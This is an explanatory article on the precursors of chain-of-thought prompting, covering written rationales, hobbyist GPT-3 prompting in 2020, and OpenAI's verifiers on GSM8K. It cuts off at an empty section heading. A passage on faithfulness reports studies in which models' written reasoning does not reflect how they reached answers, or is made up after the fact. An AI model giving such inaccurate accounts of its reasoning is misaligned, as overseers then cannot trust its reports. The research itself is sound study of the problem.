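# Precursors of chain-of-thought: rationales, scratchpads and verifiers before 2022

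## What chain-of-thought prompting is and what it drew on

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. The user puts a few worked examples before the question, and the model continues in the same format. Researchers at Google published the method in January 2022, but the idea of having a model show its working is older. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups trained models on written solutions, explanations and step-by-step records of computations. In 2020, hobbyists found that a suitable prompt could produce similar behaviour without further training.

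### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole output y₁ … yₙ, given an input x, is therefore a product:

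p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Each run of the network performs a fixed number of mathematical operations, as Amii's *Chain of Thought Explained* (2026) points out, so a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next word. A model that answers directly has to solve the problem in very few runs. If it writes out steps first, it gets more runs, and later runs can use the partial results already in the text.

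There are three ways to get a model to write such steps. Training from scratch starts with random values for the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour, also called weights) and adjusts them using examples. Fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of one task. Few-shot prompting leaves the parameters unchanged and puts a few solved examples in the input. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, made few-shot prompting popular because it could do many tasks this way.

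### The method

An ordinary few-shot example consists of a question and its answer. *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made one change to this format, adding the steps between the question and the answer.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" opens with an example about tennis balls. Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each, and the question is how many he has now. In the ordinary format, the example gives only the answer, 11. In the chain-of-thought format, it gives the steps before the answer: Roger started with 5, 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The prompt ends with a new question about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. After the ordinary example, the model outputs 27. After the worked example, it outputs 23 − 20 = 3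 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for all but one of their maths benchmarks. The exception was AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra dataset that Ling and colleagues released in 2017. For AQuA, Wei and colleagues used four examples from the training set, along with their written solutions.

### What the results compare

The headline result is on GSM8K, a 2021 dataset of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of the test problems with ordinary few-shot prompting and 56.9% with chains of thought. (The abstract of the paper's April 2022 revision gives 58.1%, and the final version gives 58.6% when a calculator program redoes the model's arithmetic.) Wei and colleagues compared these figures with 33% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the dataset and 55% for the best earlier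 system, a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a second model that chose among its solutions.

The base models differ, so these results don't show that prompting beats fine-tuning. PaLM has three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and was trained on different data, and there is no result for PaLM fine-tuned on the same problems. The closest to a like-for-like test is text-davinci-002, a later version of GPT-3, which rose from 15.6% to 46.9% with chains of thought. That is well above 33% and well below 55%, but even this comparison is not clean, because OpenAI had trained that version further since 2020. The solid finding is the improvement within a single model, which took eight examples where fine-tuning had used thousands.

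The gains were also uneven. Chain-of-thought prompting left PaLM's score on one-step problems unchanged at 94.1%, and it lowered GPT-3's score on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, from 79.5% to 73.5%.

Small models mostly did worse with steps than without. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved, as reported in the final version of the paper. LaMDA is an earlier Google model built for dialogue.

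| Model | Parameters | Ordinary few-shot prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Wei and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at around 100 billion parameters. That figure is rough, because the method already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion parameters, a far larger gain than LaMDA made at twice the size. Size therefore can't be the only factor, and the researchers caution that it is often confounded with others, such as the amount of computation used in training.

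"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" examined 45 problems that the 62-billion-parameter PaLM got wrong, to see how a larger model improved the results. The model had misunderstood the question in 20, left out a step in 18, and made various other errors in the remaining 7. The largest PaLM fixed a good share of each kind. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the model must find the number of pieces. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the wire's length to 48 inches and divided by 6. Much smaller models often repeated themselves or never reached an answer.

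### Three controls

A higher score after a longer output could have several causes, so Wei and colleagues tested three variants of the prompt. They used the largest LaMDA model because queries to GPT-3 and PaLM were limited and expensive. The gain they had to explain on GSM8K was therefore LaMDA's, from 6.5% to 14.3%, which was much smaller than PaLM's.

In one variant the examples showed only an equation before the answer. If the benefit came simply from writing down the right sum, this should have been enough, but LaMDA scored 5.4%. On easier datasets the equation did help. It gave nearly the whole gain on ASDiv, a set of simpler word problems (45.9%, against 46.6% for full chains and 40.1% for ordinary prompting). The ordinary language seems to matter when the hard part is getting from the story to the equation. The paper illustrates this with a ping-pong player who scores 4 points in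 the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. With equations only, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of the points. (It then got the sum wrong too. The expression comes to 9, which happens to be the correct answer, and the model wrote 6.)

Another variant replaced the steps with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation, to test whether extra tokens and the computation that comes with them are enough by themselves. LaMDA scored 6.4%, no better than with ordinary prompting, so an off-the-shelf model gained nothing from the padding. The test is a bit narrow, since nobody had trained LaMDA to make use of dots, and a full chain of thought is usually longer than its equation.

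The last variant kept the steps but moved them after the answer. If the worked examples helped only by making the model recall relevant knowledge, this prompt should still have raised the score. The score was 6.1%. A model generates each token based only on earlier text, so steps that it writes after an answer can't contribute to that answer.

The same pattern is much stronger on a toy task, joining the last letters of the words in a name ("Elon Musk" gives "nk"). LaMDA succeeded 5.8% of the time with ordinary prompting, 77.5% with chains of thought, 7.2% with dots, and 0% with the steps after the answer.

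The exact wording of the steps was not critical in arithmetic. Chains written by two other people gave 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K. Three sets of examples drawn from GSM8K, with solutions by crowdworkers, gave between 12.6% and 12.7%, so text written as training data in 2021 also worked as a prompt. On other tasks, the wording could determine whether a prompt worked. Two of the researchers failed to write a prompt that would get a model to reverse a list of five items, and a third then wrote one that let the model solve the task perfectly.

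### The two ideas behind it

Wei and colleagues describe their method as combining two existing ideas, rationales and few-shot prompting. A rationale is a written solution that leads to the answer. Earlier groups had taught models to produce rationales, but this required large sets of good written solutions, which take a lot of work to create. Few-shot prompting needs only a few examples, but it did poorly on multi-step problems, and Google Research's *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* reports that larger models helped little with these. Chain-of-thought prompting puts rationales into the few-shot examples, so people need to write only a handful of solutions. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, written outside Wei's group, similarly traces this line of work to prompting research and to Ling and colleagues' explanations.

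The final version of the paper, from January 2023, credits Ling and colleagues with pioneering the use of natural-language rationales for maths word problems. It cites Cobbe and colleagues (2021) for building a larger dataset and fine-tuning a pretrained model on it, and Nye and colleagues (2021) for having models predict a program's output by first predicting its intermediate results. Rajani and colleagues (2019) appear only in an appendix, as an example of fine-tuning on human-written explanations.

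The first version of Wei and colleagues' paper credited earlier work differently. Its related-work section listed Ling and colleagues under program induction and named Cobbe's and Nye's papers as the most closely related. Wei and colleagues also wrote that theirs was "the first to use a prompting-based approach" to show that sufficiently large off-the-shelf models could reason. The corresponding passage in the final version still contrasts prompting with fine-tuning but drops the word "first".

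### The players who got there in 2020

According to *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, early users of GPT-3 had found the technique in July 2020. Some used the model through OpenAI's API, and others through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that offered a GPT-3 model called Dragon. The model failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication, when given a problem directly. But when players set up a scene in which a fictional character worked through the problem in conversation, they could often coax it to the right answer.

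Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists threads on 4chan's video-games board, including one in which a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo* does arithmetic, and two posts by the user kleptid dated 17 July 2020. It also lists Robertson's 2020 essay *You can probably amplify GPT-3 directly*. In the comments on the essay, one reader suggested having GPT-3 work through an algorithm in dialogue and then write code for it.

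Gwern offers a simple explanation of why writing out the steps helps. If a problem takes n steps, a language model gets each one right with probability P, and one mistake ruins everything after it, then the chance of a correct answer is Pⁿ. For five steps, P = 0.90 gives about 59% and P = 0.99 gives about 95%, so a modest improvement on each step makes a correct answer much more likely. Writing out the steps makes each one easier and raises P. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and never corrected later, which may not hold for real outputs. Gwern also guesses that GPT-3 didn't write out its steps unprompted because people rarely write out all their working, so a model that imitates their text goes straight to an answer.

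The idea soon reached the research literature. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued that the examples in a few-shot prompt often serve to point the model to a task it has already learned, and that a well-chosen instruction can do the same. They also recommended spreading a problem over more tokens before asking for an answer. One of their prompts for a small function problem ends with "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They illustrated the technique but did not measure how much it helped across reasoning benchmarks.

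The journalist Alex Reisner retold the players' story in *The Atlantic* in April 2026, in "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI 'Reasoning'". He says the AI industry is just copying a trick that gamers on 4chan invented in 2020. The date fits Gwern's record, but "just copying" goes too far. The players trained nothing, whereas the reasoning models that companies now sell are specially trained to reason, as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes.

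The evidence from 2020 also differs in kind from that in the 2022 paper. A screenshot of GPT-3 getting a multiplication right doesn't show how many attempts came before it, or how often the model would have been right without the character, and Gwern's account gives no success rates. Wei and colleagues reported those rates across several families of models and many tasks, along with the controls. But the players got an off-the-shelf model to work through a problem from a prompt alone about eighteen months before Wei and colleagues did.

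## Rationales: learning from written solutions and explanations

The players who got GPT-3 to work through sums had a model that could already write fluent text. No such model existed three years earlier, so researchers who wanted a network to write out its reasoning steps had to train it on steps written by people. They tried this on algebra problems and later on commonsense questions.

### Algebra problems as hidden programs

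*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Wang Ling and colleagues, 2017) introduced AQuA-RAT, the algebra dataset from which Wei's group later took some of its prompt examples. The dataset started with 34,202 practice questions for exams such as the GMAT and GRE, two admission tests for graduate study. Crowdworkers added 70,318 problems with solutions, each modeled on a question they chose from a set of five. Each problem has five answer options and a rationale, on average just over 100 tokens long. Ling's group set aside 250 problems for testing and removed close copies of them from the training set by hand.

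A short program of arithmetic operations can solve many of these problems, but the dataset doesn't contain the programs, so the model has to find them. With only the question and the final answer, there are far too many candidates, and a wrong program can produce the right option by luck. A rationale narrows the search because it contains the intermediate results, so the model can look for the few operations that produce the next number instead of searching for the whole program at once. Ling and colleagues report that their method failed without the rationales, though they give no figure.

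Their model writes a program one instruction at a time. It can use 22 operations, including arithmetic, counting combinations and converting text to numbers. The simplest emits a word. For each instruction, the model chooses an operation, its inputs, and whether the result goes into the visible rationale or a hidden memory. The inputs can come from the model's vocabulary, the question or earlier results.

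One problem asks for the probability that two cards drawn from a pack of 52 are both kings. The human solution first counts the ways to draw any two cards, which is 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326. It then counts the ways to draw two of the four kings, which is 6, and divides to get 6/1,326 = 1/221. In the matching program, the first 14 instructions only emit words and symbols, up to "n(s) =". The next eight produce "52C2 = 1326", where C stands for combinations:

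| Instruction | What it does | Result | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Converts the word "52" in the question to a number | 52 | Memory |
| 16 | Converts that number back to text | "52" | Rationale |
| 17–19 | Emit three symbols | "C", "2", "=" | Rationale |
| 20 | Converts the "2" it has just written to a number | 2 | Memory |
| 21 | Counts the ways to choose 2 items from 52 | 1,326 | Memory |
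| 22 | Converts that number to text | "1326" | Rationale |

Once the program has produced 1/221, a further operation can look this value up among the five options and return its letter.

Training raises the probability of the human rationale. Let x be the question with its options, y the rationale with the answer letter, and z a program. Many different programs can print the same text, so the model adds up their probabilities:

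p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all programs z that output exactly y

There are too many such programs to list, and a random program will almost never reproduce a hundred tokens of text. Ling and colleagues therefore built programs token by token, keeping only the instructions that could lead to the next token of the human rationale with at most one hidden intermediate value, not counting conversions between text and numbers. The step to 1,326 passes this test. A solution that jumped straight from 52 cards to 1/221 would fail because both counts would be hidden. The method therefore relied on people writing out their solutions in small steps.

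The model chose the right option for 36.4% of the test problems, where guessing would give 20%. Three ordinary sequence models, which produce text without arithmetic operations, scored between 20.2% and 20.8%. With 250 test problems, the margin of error is about six points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead.

The ordinary models wrote rationales too. The most basic one often produced little more than "Answer should be D". Another could copy numbers from the question, and its text was much closer to the human solutions. It scored 21.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, against 8.6 for the basic model, but got only 20.4% of the answers right. These were small networks trained from scratch. Writing out steps didn't lift their accuracy above chance, but adding the ability to calculate did.

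Even the full model mostly solved problems that need one or two operations. In one problem, someone cuts each cake into 10 slices and ends up with 120 slices, and the model divides 120 by 10 to get 12 cakes. Ling and colleagues considered longer solutions an unsolved problem.

### Faults in the written solutions

The dataset also had serious faults. In *MathQA* (2019), Amini, Gabriel and colleagues found that crowdworkers had often changed the story or numbers in a problem without correcting the solution to match. Other solutions omitted most or all of the necessary steps. They counted 97,467 training problems, of which 17,294 were duplicates and 65,991 were solvable by the methods of the time. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues make similar complaints about templated problems and poor quality control.

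Amini and colleagues first tried to extract programs automatically from the numbers in the rationales. Only 61% of the problems passed a human check, mainly because the rationales left out important numbers and operations. This is a problem for Ling's method, which needs those steps. Amini's group then had crowdworkers build the programs directly, choosing from 58 operations. This produced MathQA, which contains about 37,000 problems from AQuA-RAT with a formal program for each.

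A network trained on MathQA scored 37.9% on the AQuA test set, compared with 36.4% for Ling's model. The gain was only about four problems, but the network had less than half as much training data. MathQA's formal programs lacked the ordinary language of the rationales. Cobbe and colleagues, who wrote GSM8K as a cleaner replacement, cite an estimate that about 30% of MathQA has inconsistencies.

### Explanations for commonsense questions

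Everyday questions usually involve no calculation that a program could do, but a model may lack a fact about the world that it needs to answer them. By 2019, some language models had learned many such facts from large amounts of text. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, tried to extract those facts as explanations.

The CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations) dataset adds human explanations to questions from CommonsenseQA, which at first had three answer options per question. One question is what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends, and the options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". Crowdworkers saw each question with the correct answer marked, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote a sentence on why the answer was right. For the hamburger question, the explanation was "Usually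 a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." CoS-E covers 7,610 training questions and 950 development questions, which researchers use to check a model while building it.

The method, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), uses two models. Rajani and colleagues fine-tuned GPT, OpenAI's 2018 predecessor to GPT-3, to generate explanations like those in CoS-E from a question and its answer options, followed by the words "commonsense says". They then fine-tuned BERT, a Google model that classifies text instead of writing it, to score each option separately, given the question and GPT's explanation.

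The table shows the percentage of questions that BERT answered correctly. A dash marks a combination that the paper does not report.

| Explanations given to BERT | Three options, development | Three options, test | Five options, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | – | 56.7 |
| Human, during training only | 65.5 | 60.2 | 58.2 |
| GPT's, during training and testing | 72.6 | 64.7 | 55.7 |
| Human, during training and testing | 89.8 | – | – |

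CAGE scored about ten points higher on the three-option test than the best earlier system, a GPT model that answered directly and scored 54.8%. Some of that gain probably comes from BERT and not from the explanations, since BERT scored 60.2% without seeing any explanation at test time. The comparison on development data is fairer, and there GPT's explanations added almost nine points.

The gain disappeared on a later, harder version of CommonsenseQA with five options, where CAGE did slightly worse than BERT alone. Rajani and colleagues found that, in the errors, GPT's explanation often contained the correct answer but BERT selected a different one. Accuracy also fell by 0.6 and 0.3 points on two other commonsense tests when explanations were added.

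### Answer leakage

The 89.8% in the last row is an unreliable measure of how much good explanations could help, because of answer leakage: an explanation can give the answer away, so a reader can pick the right option without understanding the reason. The people who wrote the explanations could see the correct answer, and 58% of the explanations contain it. When Rajani and colleagues gave BERT the human explanation and the options but hid the question, it still scored 84.5%.

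Leakage doesn't account for all of the gain from explanations. Rajani and colleagues ran another test using only the explanations that shared no word with any option, which were 23% of the total. BERT scored 67.6%, compared with 63.8% without explanations. GPT's own explanations mentioned one of the options 43% of the time, and BERT chose that option in only about a fifth of those cases.

Later studies found problems with the human explanations in CoS-E. In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) reported that raters judged only 16 out of 100 to support the answer. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, the explanation was "health complications". In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted by hand all 1,221 development explanations for the five-option version. About 88% added no background knowledge. Roughly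 half of those leaked the answer (such as "discount shop retail shop" for a question about cheap books), and the rest did not (such as "This word is most relevant").

The few good explanations did seem to help. Sun and colleagues found 59 that gave background knowledge without leaking the answer. On those questions, T5 (a Google text-to-text model) scored about 60% when it was given the explanation and had some training on explanations, while a T5 trained without any scored 41%. But when they trained T5 to write the explanations itself, it scored around 44% using them, compared with 57% when it answered directly. So the hard part was getting a model to write a useful explanation without already having the answer.

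Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that separates leakage from content. They train a second model, the simulator, to predict the first model's answer. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation alone. By this broader definition, about 85% of human explanations in CoS-E leak. They then measure how much the explanation improves the simulator's accuracy over the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and take the plain average:

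LAS = ½ (gain on non-leaking explanations + gain on leaking explanations)

Weighting the two groups equally keeps the larger, leaking group from dominating the score. On the three-option questions, human explanations scored 14.7 points and explanations from a rebuilt version of CAGE scored 3.8.

The rebuilt CAGE also failed to reproduce the original gain in accuracy. With T5 in both roles, Hase and colleagues got 66.7% on the development questions, against 68.8% for T5 answering directly. With GPT-2 generating the explanations and BERT using them to answer, they got 63.2%, against 67.9% for BERT alone. These differences are close to the margin of error, so they don't show that the explanations reduced accuracy. But they make the original nine-point gain look fragile, particularly as this BERT baseline was four points higher than Rajani and colleagues' baseline.

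### Which comes first, the explanation or the answer

CAGE generates an explanation before predicting the answer. Rajani and colleagues also tried the reverse order, in which GPT receives an answer followed by "because" and completes the sentence. They called this rationalization and did not regard it as reasoning, since the answer is already fixed. Wei's later control experiment, which put the reasoning steps after the answer, relied on the same point.

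The two orders produced similar explanations, often identical or differing only in word order or in which option they named. People who saw only the explanation and the options correctly guessed the model's answer 42% of the time with either order, compared with 52% for human explanations and 33% for random guessing.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had earlier found, in *e-SNLI*, that explaining first made answers worse. They added human explanations to a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, if a man leans over a pickup truck, he is touching a truck, and the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it.

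A network that predicted the label and then explained it reached 83.96% accuracy, practically the same as the 84.01% without explanations. When Camburu and colleagues had one network write the explanation and another predict the label from it, accuracy fell to between 81.6% and 81.7%, but the explanations improved. Among the correctly labelled pairs in a sample of 100 test pairs, 50% to 64% of the explanations were correct, compared with 35% when the label came first. This comparison slightly favours the explain-first networks, because the researchers had selected them for the quality of their explanations and the other network for its labels.

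Unlike in CAGE, the second network received only the explanation, not the original sentences. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) used T5 to test how much this matters in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*. With human explanations from e-SNLI, hiding the sentences lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 97.7%. Replacing the human explanations with generated ones lowered it much more, to 89.1%. The loss in e-SNLI therefore probably came mostly from bad explanations.

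Wiegreffe and colleagues also give a reason to expect bad explanations from a model that explains before it answers. The explanation has to support some answer, so the model must already have chosen one implicitly, without direct training in choosing. They trained a classifier to pick the answer to three-option CoS-E questions from the explanation alone. It was right 53% of the time with explanations from an explain-first model, and 62% with those from a model trained to produce both answer and explanation. This objection is strongest for one-sentence explanations of commonsense facts. In a card problem, a model can compute 1,326 without first determining that the answer is 1/221.

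Greg Durrett's lecture slides *Text rationales, Chain-of-thought* describe early prompting tests that put the explanation either before or after the answer. On three reading and inference tasks with text-davinci-001, an early GPT-3 variant, explanations brought small gains at best, and neither order was consistently better.

### Whether an explanation shows how the model got its answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it is something a person might have said. Training a model on human explanations directly rewards it only for plausibility.

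Ling and colleagues claimed that their rationales were more faithful than most because the model produces the rationale on the way to the answer instead of inventing it afterwards. This is partly right. When their program computes 1,326 and prints it, the number comes from that calculation, and anyone can inspect the instruction. But the model generates the surrounding words by prediction, like any other text model, and after the rationale it only has to produce a letter from A to E, which need not depend on the last number.

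There is some direct evidence that CAGE's explanations influenced BERT's choice of answer. When Rajani and colleagues replaced the explanations for 50 questions with misleading ones, accuracy dropped from 60% to 30%, below the 50% baseline without explanations. The test can't show why GPT wrote a particular explanation. Narang and colleagues, whose model gave its answer before its explanation, warned that it could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation.

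The same question now applies to chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models that resemble Rajani's test. Researchers cut a chain short, paraphrase it or insert a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. How faithful the text is depends on the model, the task and the structure of the chain.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in ordinary use, without planting hints or editing the text. If two questions logically require opposite answers and a model answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments probably did not determine the answer. Reasoning models did better on such tests than other models but were still not entirely faithful.

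Quanta Magazine reports a 2025 study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that his company's models reason as a human would. Outsiders can't easily check this, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought.

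## Verifiers: choosing among many written solutions

CAGE generated one explanation for each question, and BERT had to use it even if it was bad. In October 2021, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI instead generated a hundred solutions to each maths problem and trained a second model, the verifier, to pick the best one. Their paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, also introduced GSM8K, the dataset used for the headline result for chain-of-thought prompting.

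### The dataset and its calculator

GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve all of them. Contractors wrote the problems and explained their solutions in ordinary language. To avoid the near-copies that had spoiled AQuA-RAT, Cobbe and colleagues measured how similar the problems were and gave the writers feedback. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the researchers repaired or discarded those with conflicting answers. In a final check on a smaller subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, and the researchers used that figure to estimate how many are broken or ambiguous.

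In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally. Slightly shortened, the solution looks like this:

```
Beth bakes 4*2 = <<4*2=8>>8 dozen cookies.
That makes 12*8 = <<12*8=96>>96 cookies.
Each person eats 96/16 = <<96/16=6>>6 cookies.
```

The parts in double angle brackets are calculator annotations. The researchers added them automatically, and the model learned to write them like any other text. At test time, once the model has written `<<12*8=`, a program calculates the product and inserts 96 in place of the model's own next tokens. The model then continues from there.

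The calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but the model can still set up the wrong calculation. In another problem, Bob splits $27,000 among three schools to buy books, and 100 books cost $500. A fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54, treated 54 as the number of books, and divided by 3 to get 18. Both divisions are correct, but each $500 buys 100 books, so the answer is 1,800 books per school.

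### What happened without the steps

The 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% when Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned it on full solutions, but only 5.2% when they fine-tuned it to give the answer directly. This is the paper's most important result for chain-of-thought, though it takes up just two sentences. The model trained to answer directly presumably couldn't use the calculator, since it had nowhere to write the annotations, so the missing steps may not explain the whole drop.

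Wei's chain-of-thought prompt later failed to help a GPT-3 model of about this size. So small models could benefit from intermediate steps, but only after training on them.

Writing out steps still helps much stronger models. In *ReasonAgain*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,121 GSM8K problems. The model got 66.6% right when asked for the answer alone and 93.7% when given Wei's eight worked examples.

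### Training and using the verifier

Cobbe and colleagues started from GPT-3 models, mainly those with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems and their solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the data.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in total, and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone.
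3. Train a verifier for one epoch to predict these labels. It starts as a copy of the generator.
4. For each test problem, sample 100 new solutions, score them with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

Using a verifier to choose among samples only helps if the samples differ. Suppose a generator has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. If the generator writes the same solution every time, that chance stays at 5%.

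The generator is trained for only two epochs because seeing the same solutions repeatedly makes it overconfident, and it then explores fewer alternatives. When the researchers trained the 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, its accuracy on a single attempt kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply.

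The verifier gives a score after every token, not just at the end. Let c be 1 if the solution reaches the right answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let vₜ be the score after token t. Training reduces the squared error:

L = Σ (vₜ − c)², summed over all tokens t in the solution

The best possible vₜ is the average of c over all solutions that begin with the same t tokens, which is the probability that a solution with this beginning will end in the right answer. A verifier that scores whole solutions makes only one such prediction, after the last token.

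The token-level verifier learned more slowly but eventually performed better, while the whole-solution verifier soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that scoring every token encourages the verifier to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. But dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, brought the whole-solution verifier to a similar level. Token-level scoring therefore seems to be one of several ways to prevent overfitting.

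### A small example of selection

Here are four possible solutions to the cookie problem, with invented scores:

| Solution | Steps | Answer | Label by final answer | Verifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen; 8 × 12 = 96; 96 / 16 = 6 | 6 | Correct | 0.88 |
| B | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 | Correct | 0.31 |
| C | 4 × 12 = 48; 48 / 16 = 3 | 3 | Incorrect | 0.52 |
| D | 2 × 12 = 24; 24 × 4 = 96; 96 / 16 = 6 | 6 | Correct | 0.84 |

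The method returns solution A. Solution B is nonsense that happens to give the right number. Training labels and reported accuracy both depend only on the final answer, so B would get the same label as A in training and would count as a success if the verifier picked it on a test problem.

A verifier can learn to judge solutions better than its labels do. In one of the paper's hand-picked examples, the verifier gave a low score to a solution that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. But in another, it gave a high score to a solution that subtracts $400 from the price of the wrong jewel.

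### What the verifier added

With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues compare this gain to making the model 30 times larger. But writing 100 solutions with the small model takes roughly three times as much computation as writing one with the large model, even before the verifier scores them. When the generator and verifier each had 175 billion parameters, the method reached 55%, a score Wei's group later narrowly passed.

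Verifiers brought no benefit when trained on little data. Cobbe and colleagues think that such verifiers memorise the right answers before they learn to recognise good reasoning. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the researchers suspected that verifiers often rely on fairly crude cues.

Accuracy for the 6-billion-parameter models rose with the number of solutions sampled per problem, up to about 400, then fell. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that the verifier scores highest, which the method then selects. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a related problem in systems that use a verifier to guide a solution while the model is still writing it. These systems' advantage over plain repeated sampling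 shrank as the number of samples grew, especially on harder problems.

Voting gives some protection against verifier errors. If the verifier had wrongly given solution C in the example a score of 0.93, choosing the highest-scoring solution would have returned 3. A vote among the three highest-scoring solutions would still give 6, by two votes to one. Cobbe and colleagues found that voting worked best among the top three to five solutions with 100 samples, and among about the top 30 with 3,200 samples.

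Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted every solution but weighted its vote by its score:

total for answer a = Σ vᵢ, summed over all solutions i that end in a

In the altered example, the answer 6 gets a total of 0.88 + 0.31 + 0.84 = 2.03, and the answer 3 gets 0.93. Adding up the scores for each answer reduced the error rate by about one percentage point compared with taking the single highest-scoring solution.

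A month before OpenAI's paper, *Generate & Rank* (Shen, Yin and colleagues, 2021) also combined a generator with a ranking model, but its generator wrote equations such as 25 × 12 / 20 without any explanation. Like Cobbe's system, it labelled candidates by their numerical result, but it also made extra wrong candidates by altering correct equations. On Math23K, a set of Chinese word problems, it scored 85.4%, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier system and 80.8% for its own base model without ranking.

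Shen and colleagues trained one network to both generate and rank solutions, and gained 2.2 points over training a separate generator and ranker. Cobbe and colleagues instead kept the two models separate to prevent the generator from overfitting.

### The forecast of 10¹⁶ parameters

Cobbe and colleagues also used a forecast to argue for verifiers. If accuracy kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, a fine-tuned model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems, roughly 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has. They called the extrapolation naive, and added that the 175-billion-parameter model would probably need at least 100 times as much training data to reach 80%.

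Two years later, Liu, Bubeck and colleagues (2023), in *TinyGSM*, reached 81.5% on GSM8K with a generator and a verifier of 1.3 billion parameters each. They had GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million GSM8K-style problems with solutions written as Python programs, and fine-tuned the generator on these. The generator alone scored 68.2%. The verifier, trained with the original GSM8K problems, chose among 48 solutions and raised the score by 13 points, which put it above GPT-3.5's 77.4%.

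This doesn't strictly refute the forecast, which assumed the original training data and no verifier. A closer test is MetaMath, a fine-tuned model in *TinyGSM*'s comparison, which has 70 billion parameters and scored 82.3% with a single attempt per problem and no verifier. It is about 140,000 times smaller than the model size in the forecast, but it too had extra training data and a newer base model. The forecast's straight line described the effect of changing only model size, and researchers soon changed other factors too.

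### Scoring the steps

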